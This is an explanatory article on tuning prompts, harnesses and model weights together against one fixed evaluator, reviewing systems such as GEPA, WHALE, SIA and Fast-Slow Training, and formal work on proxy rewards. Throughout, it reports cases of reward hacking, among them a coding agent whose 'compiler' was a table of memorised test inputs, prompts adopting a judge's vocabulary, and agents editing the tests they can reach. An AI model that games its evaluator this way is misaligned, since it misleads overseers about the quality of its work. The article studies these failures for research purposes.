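# Tuning prompts and model weights together against one fixed evaluator: what goes wrong, how to tell, and what helps

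## What does it mean to tune a prompt and a model against one evaluator?

Joint tuning means improving a language model and the prompt or code around it in one process, using the same score to decide which changes to keep. A language model's behavior depends on its weights (the numerical parameters that training changes), the text it receives, and what other software does with its output. Most research has worked on either the weights or the surrounding prompt and code, but not both at once. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe one line of work that rewrites the surrounding code while keeping the weights fixed, and another that trains the weights while keeping the code fixed. Their own system changes both.

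An evaluator is whatever turns an output into a numerical score, such as a test suite, an answer checker, or another model acting as judge. A fixed evaluator stays the same throughout tuning. If it does not check some property of the output, changes to the prompt or the weights can remove that property without lowering the score.

### A coding agent and its parts

SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for agents that repair software faults, has 500 tasks drawn from real issue reports on GitHub, and a test suite checks whether each repair worked. In such an agent, the model proposes what to do next. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is everything that runs around the model. *Meta-Harness* (2026) defines it as the code that determines "what to store, retrieve, and show to the model".

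A harness can be as small as mini-swe-agent, which has about 100 lines and is one of several used in *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026). Such a harness sends the model its instructions and the issue report. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of turns. The evaluator then runs its tests on the changed code and returns pass or fail. Larger harnesses add a planning phase, special tools or rules for trimming a long conversation. These choices matter a good deal. *Meta-Harness* cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness around the same model.

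A prompt is the simplest harness, a fixed text placed before every task. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat prompt writing as the earliest of four stages of agent engineering, and note that a single prompt around one model can work as a lightweight agent. Because a prompt is a restricted kind of harness, evidence about tuned prompts may not carry over to harnesses whose tools and stopping rules can also change.

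Papers differ on where the harness ends and the evaluator begins. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) counts an evaluation component as part of the harness and studies repairs to it. When the evaluator is fixed, it is clearer to treat the two as separate. The harness may contain its own checks, such as a rule that the agent must run the visible tests before it stops. Joint tuning may rewrite those checks, but not the evaluator that produces the score.

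### The joint objective

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, express the goal of joint tuning as one function of both parts. In slightly simplified notation:

J(θ, h) = E[ R(x, τ) ], with x drawn from P and τ drawn from π(· | x; θ, h)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and h for the harness. Each task x is drawn from a distribution P. One complete run, τ (tau), consists of every model message, tool call and result. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same task can produce different runs. The probability of each run, given the task, weights and harness, is π. The evaluator R returns a number between 0 and 1, and E means the average over tasks and runs. If an agent attempts 500 tasks once each and passes 300, the estimate of J is 0.6.

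Joint tuning searches for the pair (θ, h) with the highest J. Prompt tuning is the special case where only the text inside h can vary. The weights and the harness affect the score jointly through π, so J does not split into separate contributions from each. The effect of a new harness on J depends on which weights run inside it.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

R is a proxy reward, the number that the optimiser maximises. For the coding agent, it is whether the tests pass. The true reward is how well the output does what somebody wanted, including whatever the evaluator does not check. For a patch, that means whether it fixes the bug and leaves the rest of the program sound and maintainable. We use a proxy because nobody can compute the true reward in full.

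Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or leaves it unimproved. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a blatant example, in which a coding agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. In the same experiments, for example, all the models reached nearly the same high score on the tests they could see, but their results on hidden tests of the same programs varied widely, so the visible score was little help in identifying the good programs.

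Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which covers cases where the true reward falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with, and that a definition needs a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad. The looser definition used above suits joint tuning better, because tuning can also raise the score without making the work better or worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports such a case from a production system. A prompt change that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

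### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to change weights with a score. The model produces several outputs for a task, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the simple version that Kim and colleagues use, the training program discards the failed runs and trains the model to imitate the rest. Prompt search uses the score to change the prompt instead. A program, often another language model, proposes new prompts, the evaluator scores the resulting outputs, and the search keeps the best-scoring prompt. The proposer may also read detailed logs, but the search still selects prompts by score. Both methods therefore favor an accepted error, meaning a wrong output that the evaluator passes, as much as a correct output.

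The optimiser increases the parts of the score that the model is able to earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that cannot yet solve its maths problems but earns some reward for putting an answer in the required box. Its formatting score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero.

KL divergence measures how far tuning has moved a model's outputs. It is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability after tuning and its probability before. Suppose a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37; with no change it would be zero. Training from human feedback commonly penalises this movement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a form in which the optimiser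 maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

A new prompt also changes the model's outputs, so the same measure applies to it. The number of edited words can't replace that measure because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change behaviour substantially and a long addition may do almost nothing.

### Kinds of evaluator and what they leave out

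*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers operating reinforcement learning systems, divides evaluators into programmatic verifiers, which run a check, and learned evaluators, which are models.

Test suites are verifiers, and their most obvious gap is untested inputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers who added tests to SWE-bench in 2025 found 345 patches that had wrongly passed. Testing more inputs does little to close other gaps. For example, a suite that compares actual results with expected ones doesn't check running time or memory use unless somebody writes a test for them.

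It ignores readability too. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the share for current agents may well be different.

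Tests often omit security too. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs for reassembling fragmented network data. Each passed every public test, but 22 of the 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. Another model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote web-protocol programs. Attacks on these succeeded 25% of the time when the model worked without tests and 42% of the time when it revised its code until the tests passed. The samples are small, but the second result suggests that pressure to pass tests can make an unchecked property worse.

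OpenAI notes that the tests in such benchmarks can also sometimes be too strict, because their writers meant to check one specific change and not every acceptable solution.

An answer checker only compares a model's final answer with a known one. Wang and colleagues observe that a model can guess or fabricate its reasoning and still get the full reward, so the checker doesn't test whether the model is honest about how it reached the answer.

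Learned evaluators can assess qualities such as tone, clarity and helpfulness, but they make more mistakes. A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer. According to Wang and colleagues, it may reward an authoritative manner or tidy formatting because those features were associated with human approval in its training data. A language model acting as judge evaluates the output directly, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists the known biases of such judges: they favor longer responses, a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and outputs from their own model family.

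An evaluator can fail to check a property, or check it inaccurately. Better judging fixes only the second problem. An agent can also tamper with the evaluation by editing tests it has access to.

### New inputs and a second judge

Developers commonly check a tuned system on held-out inputs, which are test cases not used in tuning, and score the outputs with the same evaluator. An independent evaluator is a second evaluator that was not used in tuning. The two checks catch different failures. Suppose a team tunes a question-answering system on 100 questions, using a language model as judge A. Afterwards, the team brings in checker B, which compares each answer with a reliable reference.

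| | Passed by judge A | Passed by checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, 100 new questions | 50 | 48 |
| After tuning, the 100 tuning questions | 90 | 50 |
| After tuning, the same 100 new questions | 88 | 49 |

The scores in judge A's column look excellent and barely drop on new questions, so the system has not memorised its tuning set. But checker B shows that the number of correct answers to new questions rose by only one, and at least 39 of the 88 answers that judge A passed are wrong. The system has learned something that raises judge A's score on any question, so testing it on more new questions would not reveal the problem if judge A still marked the answers. If the system had memorised the tuning answers instead, its score would have dropped on the new questions, and checker B would have shown no problem on the old ones.

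Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score its answers against a rubric. On held-out questions, the weak judge's score rose sharply while the score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training.

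The panel was only partly independent of the weak judge, though, because it used the same rubric and so could not penalise anything the rubric left out. Even when the model was trained with a stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who worked without it preferred the original.

The term "held-out" can mislead in this literature. In *SpecBench*, it refers to tests that examine the same program the agent wrote against the visible tests, so in the terms used here they are a second evaluator. For a database, for example, the visible tests check each command separately, and the hidden ones combine commands in a single query. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since a weak model may make an honest attempt and still fail the harder tests.

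### Two different failures

A jointly tuned pair can exploit its evaluator, so that the proxy reward goes up and the true reward does not. One part can also depend on the other, so that the weights work well only in one particular harness, or the harness only with one particular model. These problems are easy to confuse because in both cases a good score means less than it seemed to.

Partner dependence can arise even when the evaluator has no flaws. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a model whose makers had trained it on runs from OpenHands, a popular coding harness. The model resolved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified issues in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a smaller harness. The base model also dropped, from 25.2% to 14.0%, so some of the difference arises because the smaller harness gives little help, but training clearly widened it. A harness can also depend on the model it was built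 for. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered a second model's success on security tasks by 12.2 percentage points compared with the second model's ordinary harness. It raised a third model's success by 24.5 points, so changing partners does not always hurt.

Exploiting the evaluator doesn't depend on a particular pairing of prompt and model. A model that has learned to write long, confident answers because the judge scores them highly will probably keep writing them under many prompts.

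An engineer can test for exploitation by keeping the prompt and model together and changing the evaluator, and for partner dependence by keeping the evaluator and changing either the prompt or the model. If the engineer changes both the evaluator and one of the pair at once and the score falls, the drop alone doesn't show which failure caused it.

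## How are prompts and weights tuned together, and what does it gain?

Most joint tuning systems combine an existing prompt search with an existing method for training weights, and differ in how often they switch between the two. GEPA is a prompt search from 2025, and later systems either run it inside their training loop or use something similar.

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) rewrites the prompts in a language model system and leaves the weights alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built it for systems that may call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to compose an answer from the results. It needs simple starting prompts, a set of training tasks, an evaluator and a budget of trial runs. Some of the tasks serve for learning and the others for comparing candidates. Each round then goes as follows:

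1. Pick a candidate from the pool. At first the pool holds only the starting prompts.
2. Run it on a small batch of learning tasks. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores, and any text the evaluator produced on the way to a score, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show these records and the current prompt to a language model, which works out in writing what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn, one per round.
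4. Run the revised version on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not gone up.
5. Otherwise add it to the pool and score it on all the comparison tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the comparison tasks.

In step 1, GEPA chooses among candidates that hold the top score on at least one comparison task, because always picking the one with the best average tends to leave the search stuck refining a single idea. It drops any candidate that another equals or beats on every task. The rest form the Pareto frontier, and GEPA draws from them at random, weighting each by the number of tasks it leads. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A also solves task 1 and two others, but keeps B despite its low average because no other prompt solves task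 4. A leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A about three-quarters of the time. In tests on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always picking the candidate with the best average gained 6.1.

The resulting prompts are long and specific. In one question-answering system, the starting prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query, which GEPA turned into a page of advice. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

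Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt i a credit based on its reward r:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Across six benchmarks, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 48.9 using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA raised it to 54.9 using between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO did better on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

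GEPA probably learns from so few runs because it uses text feedback, while GRPO uses only a numeric score. The same text can also give the search a good deal of information about what the evaluator does and doesn't check.

### Early combinations

*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) proposed BetterTogether, a method that alternates the two kinds of tuning. It searches for good prompts, trains the weights on runs that ended in a correct answer, and then searches for prompts again to suit the changed model. Its prompt search, which is simpler than GEPA, takes worked examples from the model's own successful runs and tries different selections of them in the prompt.

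Soylu and colleagues tested three tasks with three models, and tuning both prompts and weights gave the best result in seven of the nine combinations. With Mistral-7B on questions that need several searches, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 33.8% after tuning only the prompts, 22.9% after tuning only the weights, and 37.6% after tuning both. Some of the other wins were tiny. On a flower classification task with 50 test examples, one model scored 65.3% with both and 64.0% with two rounds of prompt search, a difference of two answers over three repetitions. No order of steps was consistently best, and they wrote that they did not yet understand why both kinds of tuning matter.

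A successor, *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025), replaced training on saved runs with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new attempts as its weights change. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues optimised the prompts first, froze them, and then trained the weights. Averaged over three tasks and two models, the untuned programs scored 66.3, prompt search alone 70.0, reinforcement learning alone 71.2, and the combination 73.4. They report relative gains for the combination of 11% over the untuned programs, 5% over prompt search alone and 3% over reinforcement learning alone; the last is a difference of 2.2 points. They attribute the gains to better prompts producing better early attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on.

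The choice of prompt can also make weight training fail. In *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model under several prompts, and with the poorer ones it performed worse than with prompt search alone.

### Three systems from 2026

Fast-Slow Training switches between the two tools every few minutes. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, call the weights "slow" because they are expensive to change, and the prompts "fast". One cycle has four steps:

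1. Fetch the problems for the next six weight updates.
2. Run GEPA on these problems with the current model, starting from the prompts of the previous cycle. Keep four or eight prompts from the frontier, not just the best one.
3. Carry out six reinforcement learning updates. The model attempts each problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
4. Start again with the new weights.

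In step 3, all eight attempts at a problem form one group, so an attempt earns credit for beating attempts made under other prompts. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a piece of code, using two prompts with a separate average for each gave 39.3% accuracy, slightly below reinforcement learning without any prompt search. A shared average raised accuracy to 40.7%. The choice made little difference on a second task.

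That second task was HoVer-hard, in which the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. On both tasks, Fast-Slow Training matched reinforcement learning's best accuracy in a third as many training steps. On mathematics it needed about 70% as many. Even counting the extra runs that GEPA adds, the total number of runs at equal accuracy was 51% lower on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16% lower on mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues estimated each method's accuracy ceiling at 47.4% for Fast-Slow Training and 43.0% for reinforcement learning on CodeIO, and at 25.0% and 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

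The trained weights also stayed closer to the base model, with up to 70% less KL divergence at equal reward, though on mathematics there was no clear difference. This figure measures only how far the weights moved, not how the new prompts change the outputs. Staying close seems to have helped with later learning. After training on mathematics, a model from ordinary reinforcement learning could barely learn HoVer-hard, while one from Fast-Slow Training learned it about as well as the base model.

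WHALE searches over the whole harness. In each cycle, Kim and colleagues first train the weights for 0.6 of a pass through the training data, keeping only the runs the verifier accepts. Then they freeze the weights and run six rounds of harness search. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7 inspects the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes three new ones. They test each new harness once on 256 training tasks, and the harness with the best score so far becomes the current one. A variant ends each phase once the training score stops improving.

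A question about where the husband of the explorer Octavie Coudreau was born shows what the harness search changes. The original harness allowed the model two turns and returned one short passage per search. The first search found the husband's name, but the model used its second turn to request another search, and the run ended without an answer. The new harness allowed up to three searches and four turns, listed the articles found so far, and included an instruction to look for something new each time. The original harness and model failed this question in all eight attempts, and the tuned harness and model got it right in all eight.

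The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over eight attempts at each test item. The models have two billion parameters for search questions and mathematics, and four billion for chess.

| | Harness only | Weights only | Weights and prompts | Weights and harness (WHALE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 38.3 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics | 0.4 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| Chess puzzles | 19.8 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |

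WHALE's lead ranges from 4.15 points over tuned weights and prompts in chess to 24.38 points over harness search alone in mathematics. Kim and colleagues label the "weights and prompts" column Fast-Slow Training, but they replaced that system's reinforcement learning and GEPA with WHALE's own methods. The column therefore shows what is lost by searching only over prompts, not how WHALE compares with the system that Tiwari and colleagues built.

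SIA lets a language model choose what to tune. One model writes an initial harness for the task. After each run, a second model, the Feedback-Agent, reads the harness code, the full log and the scores. It then either rewrites the harness or picks a reinforcement learning method and starts a round of weight training. In principle it can switch between the two freely, but in all three tasks that Hebbar and colleagues report, it worked on the harness until progress stalled and then turned to the weights.

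The first task was LawBench, in which a system reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and picks the right charge out of 191. Accuracy was 13.5% with the initial harness, 50.0% after the harness updates and 70.1% after weight training, compared with an earlier record of 45.0%. On a second task, writing fast code for a graphics processor, the running time fell from 12,483 microseconds after harness updates to 1,017 after weight training, compared with a previous best of 1,161. These results show that weight training improved on harness search alone. But no task had a run with weight training alone, so they don't show whether the harness updates added anything to it.

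### Why tuning one part can help the other

WHALE's mathematics results show the interaction between harness search and weight training most clearly. About 96% of the untrained model's responses hit the length limit, and the verifier accepts only a final answer inside a box. Sixty rounds of harness search on this model, which tried response caps, turn limits and an extra step for recovering the answer, raised the share of responses with a readable answer from zero to 0.63%. Weight training made the model's responses shorter, because it used only correct runs and a run has to end to be correct. After the first short phase of weight training, six rounds of harness search raised the share of readable answers from 0.83% to 4.38%, with a tenth as many runs as the 60 rounds had used.

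So a small weight update made harness search useful where it had been nearly useless. At that stage, the model got better at finishing and putting the answer in the right place, not at mathematics.

On the search questions, harness search and weight training improved different steps. Harness search raised the share of runs that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, while weight training barely changed it. Weight training was better at helping the model extract the answer from a document it had found, with a success rate that peaked at 80%, against 57% for harness search.

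Prompts can also help weight training get started. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives them all the same credit and the model learns nothing. Tiwari and colleagues tried a path-finding puzzle that the base model almost never solved. With reinforcement learning alone, reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, it began to rise after about 50. Written feedback on where a path went wrong let GEPA improve the prompt even when there was almost no reward.

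A single round of prompt search before training was not enough to match Fast-Slow Training. Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA once, froze the best prompt and then trained the weights. This scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, practically the same as reinforcement learning alone (41.4% and 19.7%) and below Fast-Slow Training (43.7% and 22.9%). Giving the single round as much budget as Fast-Slow Training uses on prompts in a whole run did not help. Kim and colleagues tried the opposite order, with full weight training followed by a full harness search. This similarly fell well short of WHALE, reaching 43.0% on search questions and 15.6% on mathematics. They think that the weights and the harness each adapt too closely to a version of the other that is about to change.

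These findings seem to conflict with those of Ziems and colleagues, who did gain from optimising the prompt once and then training. The length of training may explain the difference. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that during reinforcement learning the model eventually learns whatever the early prompt taught. Ziems and colleagues used about 36,000 attempts per run, against roughly 77,000 for the HoVer-hard runs and more for CodeIO, so they may have stopped before the early prompt's advantage disappeared. This is a guess, since the tasks and prompt searches also differed.

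Part of the advantage also comes from using a stronger model to write the new prompts and harnesses. Fast-Slow Training uses GPT-5.2, WHALE uses Claude Opus 4.7 and SIA uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, all much stronger than the models being improved. A baseline that only trains weights gets no such help. Tiwari and colleagues also tried LANPO, in which the model reads reflections on its own earlier attempts and no stronger model is involved. It reached 18.0% on HoVer-hard, below plain reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that the stronger model's knowledge accounts for some of the gain, but it is only weak evidence because LANPO differs from Fast-Slow Training in other ways too.

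### How the papers measured these gains

Almost all of these scores come from the evaluator that guided the tuning. In WHALE, a single verifier for each task accepts the training runs, ranks the harnesses and grades the test. Fast-Slow Training is tested on new problems, but with the same kind of scoring as in training. Testing on new problems would not by itself reveal that the tuning had exploited the evaluator, as in the earlier example with judge A. Hebbar and colleagues themselves warn that two optimisers sharing one verifier can produce a pair that only looks strong.

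How much this matters depends on the evaluator. Chess puzzles with one accepted solution and competition problems with known numerical answers leave little room for exploitation. WHALE's search questions leave more, because GPT-5.4-mini judges whether an answer matches the reference. But the judge is instructed to reject answers that list several candidates or paste in a whole passage, which blocks two easy ways to get credit from a lenient judge just by including the correct name.

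Fast-Slow Training's multiple-choice physics task shows how a prompt can adapt to the form of a test. The tuned prompt contains sensible advice about units and formulas, but it also instructs the model to "infer the intended quantity from the answer units and option magnitudes" when a question is vague. This is useful in a multiple-choice exam, and a checker that only compares letters gives full credit to correct answers reached this way. The technique doesn't help with physics questions that come without answer options.

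The doubt is greater for the medical questions on which Tiwari and colleagues tested the method, because these had no exact checker. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a rubric in both training and testing, and one model scored 77.9% with Fast-Slow Training and 74.6% with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where its scores exceeded those of a stronger panel. The three-point lead could therefore come from better answers or from answers better fitted to this judge.

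Tiwari and colleagues also ran the trained models on other benchmarks without the tuned prompts, and Fast-Slow Training did about as well as reinforcement learning. This suggests that its side effects are no worse than those of reinforcement learning, but it does not test whether the gains on the original tasks are real.

The reported ceilings also need some care. They come from S-shaped curves fitted to accuracy during training and extended past the last step, so nobody observed 47.4% or 25.0%. The observed gaps are smaller. On CodeIO, the gap at the same training step is 2.3 points, compared with a fitted gap of 4.4. On HoVer-hard, the gap between the best checkpoints is 3.2 points, compared with a fitted gap of 7.7. The best observed score for reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard (19.7%) is even higher than its fitted ceiling (17.3%). This can happen because single checkpoints scatter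 around the curve, but the observed gap seems safer to quote.

WHALE has a different weakness, which is that it uses the test set to help choose its result. It returns the pair of weights and harness with the highest test accuracy, and the table reports each method's best test score. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a run produces ten versions that are all truly 25% accurate, and the test measures each with a standard error of two points. The best of the ten will score about 28% on average.

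The baselines got the same treatment, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the scores. But the mathematics test has only 60 problems, 30 from each of two years of the same competition. On the 2025 problems, WHALE beat the version that tunes only prompts by 22.5% to 20.0%, a difference of six successful attempts out of 240. Its lead over weight training alone is larger and holds in both years and on all seven sets of search questions, so I doubt that lead is due to luck.

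SIA's 70.1% on LawBench may be a training score. The benchmark has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases that Hebbar and colleagues call held out. Yet they describe each attempt during weight training as "a generated solution script executed against the test split". If those executions supplied the reward, the system was trained on the test cases, and nobody knows how it would do on new ones. The phrase could be a slip. But in their general account of harness updates, too, the agent runs on the evaluation dataset, and the Feedback-Agent reads the full log and the scores before it revises the harness.

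By the end of the harness updates, the system was using a conventional text classifier based on word and character statistics, and weight training rewarded the model for writing better classification code. Hebbar and colleagues credit the training with improving the model's understanding of neighbouring criminal charges, but better programming could explain the same rise.

SIA's third task was to clean up data on gene activity in single cells. Sequencing machines count the copies of each gene's transcript in a cell but miss many of them, and an existing method called MAGIC fills the gaps by averaging over similar cells. Harness updates tuned MAGIC's settings and raised the score from 0.048 to 0.241, barely above the previous best of 0.240. The first version after weight training added two lines of code that turn every estimate into a non-negative whole number, and the score rose to 0.289.

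Hebbar and colleagues defend this rounding by pointing out that real counts are whole numbers. But a denoised value usually estimates an average, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is generally not a whole number. If rounding improved the score this much, it may have compensated for a flaw in the estimates or for how the score transforms them.

The SIA paper reports only this score, which is based on squared error. A second metric could help settle the matter. A natural choice for count data is the Poisson likelihood, which measures how probable the true counts are given the estimates. If the estimate for a gene is 0.3 copies and the true count is one, the unrounded estimate gives that count a probability of about 0.22. Rounding the estimate to zero makes a count of one impossible, which gives the worst possible score. The two lines that raised SIA's score from 0.241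 to 0.289 could therefore make the result look much worse under another reasonable measure.

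## Why can properties the evaluator misses get worse?

An evaluator can miss a property by leaving it out of the score or by measuring it wrongly in some cases. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes the second problem in mathematics, where answer checkers built from hand-written rules can reject correct answers because they fail to recognise equivalent expressions, such as different ways of writing 0.5π.

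A property the evaluator doesn't measure gets worse when raising the score uses up something the property also needs, such as time or space in the response. An output the evaluator scores too highly becomes more common because the optimiser rewards it directly. If neither happens, an unmeasured property may stay as it was.

### Omitted properties and shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model in which people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

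Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resource to improve an attribute the evaluator scores. This would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of all four, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the optimiser shifts resources evenly from these two to the others:

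| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. It then falls below its starting value while the proxy keeps rising.

The loss in this example is modest, but a second theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and any extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically produce the second condition, because each further gain in revenue is worth less and each further loss elsewhere does more harm.

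Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result by adapting a 1991 theory of employment contracts, in which workers neglect the tasks that their pay does not measure. In their model, an AI agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. People give quality i the weight wᵢ and the evaluator gives it the weight rᵢ. The tuned agent behaves as if its weights were:

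s·rᵢ + (1 − s)·wᵢ for a quality that the evaluator measures

(1 − s)·wᵢ for a quality that it omits

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evaluator, as opposed to what people want, drives the agent's behavior.

Suppose a program should be correct and readable, and people give both qualities a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the budget is 100 units of effort, so the ideal split is 50 units each. If the evaluator measures only correctness, with a weight of 1, and s is 0.5, the agent's weights become 1 and 0.5. It then spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability, and the total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1.

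Wang and Huang prove that an omitted quality never gets more effort than it would in the ideal split, and usually gets less. They call this inevitable, but the quality can get less effort than the ideal and still get more than it did before tuning. Suppose the untuned model could use only 30 units of effort well and put 15 into each quality. If tuning raises the total to 100 and produces the 80/20 split, the effort on readability still rises from 15 to 20.

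They also argue that an evaluator that returns one number covers only one dimension of quality, however thorough it is. This can't be right in general, because in their own model what people want is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator that computed this sum correctly would lead the agent to the ideal split. Coverage therefore depends on whether each quality has the right weight in the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator returns.

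The same objection weakens Wang and Huang's result about tools, which matters for harness search because a search can add tools. They count one quality for each tool and up to one more for each pair, so an agent with 10 tools can have 55 qualities to get right and an agent with 20 can have 210. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. But a test of the finished result can catch a bad interaction between two tools even if nobody wrote a check for that pair. Wang and Huang propose giving one model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring the qualities the evaluator omits, but they don't report having done this.

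These assumptions fit some of a language model's resources better than others. If a harness allows four turns, a turn spent looking for security holes can't be spent fixing a failing test. Response limits and prompt limits force similar trade-offs. It is much less clear that weight training has a fixed budget of this kind, because a model can learn to write code that is both correct and tidy. Qualities may also improve together. Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning can help an omitted quality along with a measured one, which reduces the shortfall but does not remove it unless the two are perfectly correlated.

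Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the optimiser eventually reaches the highest possible score. Real tuning stops much earlier, and it starts from a model that already behaves well in many ways the evaluator doesn't score. I therefore think these theorems give us reason to expect pressure on omitted properties where they compete with measured ones, but don't predict how far those properties will fall.

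### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues drop the assumption of scarcity and ask whether a higher proxy reward could ever go with a lower true reward. They compare policies, meaning ways of choosing outputs, such as a model with its prompt. The proxy and the true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

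J is the average reward under each policy. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

Omitting a property does not always make a proxy hackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

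The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. The first gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while the second gets 0.5 on both.

The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. If neither reward is constant over such a set, the two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all its policies identically. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe in this strict sense only if the choice of policies is restricted.

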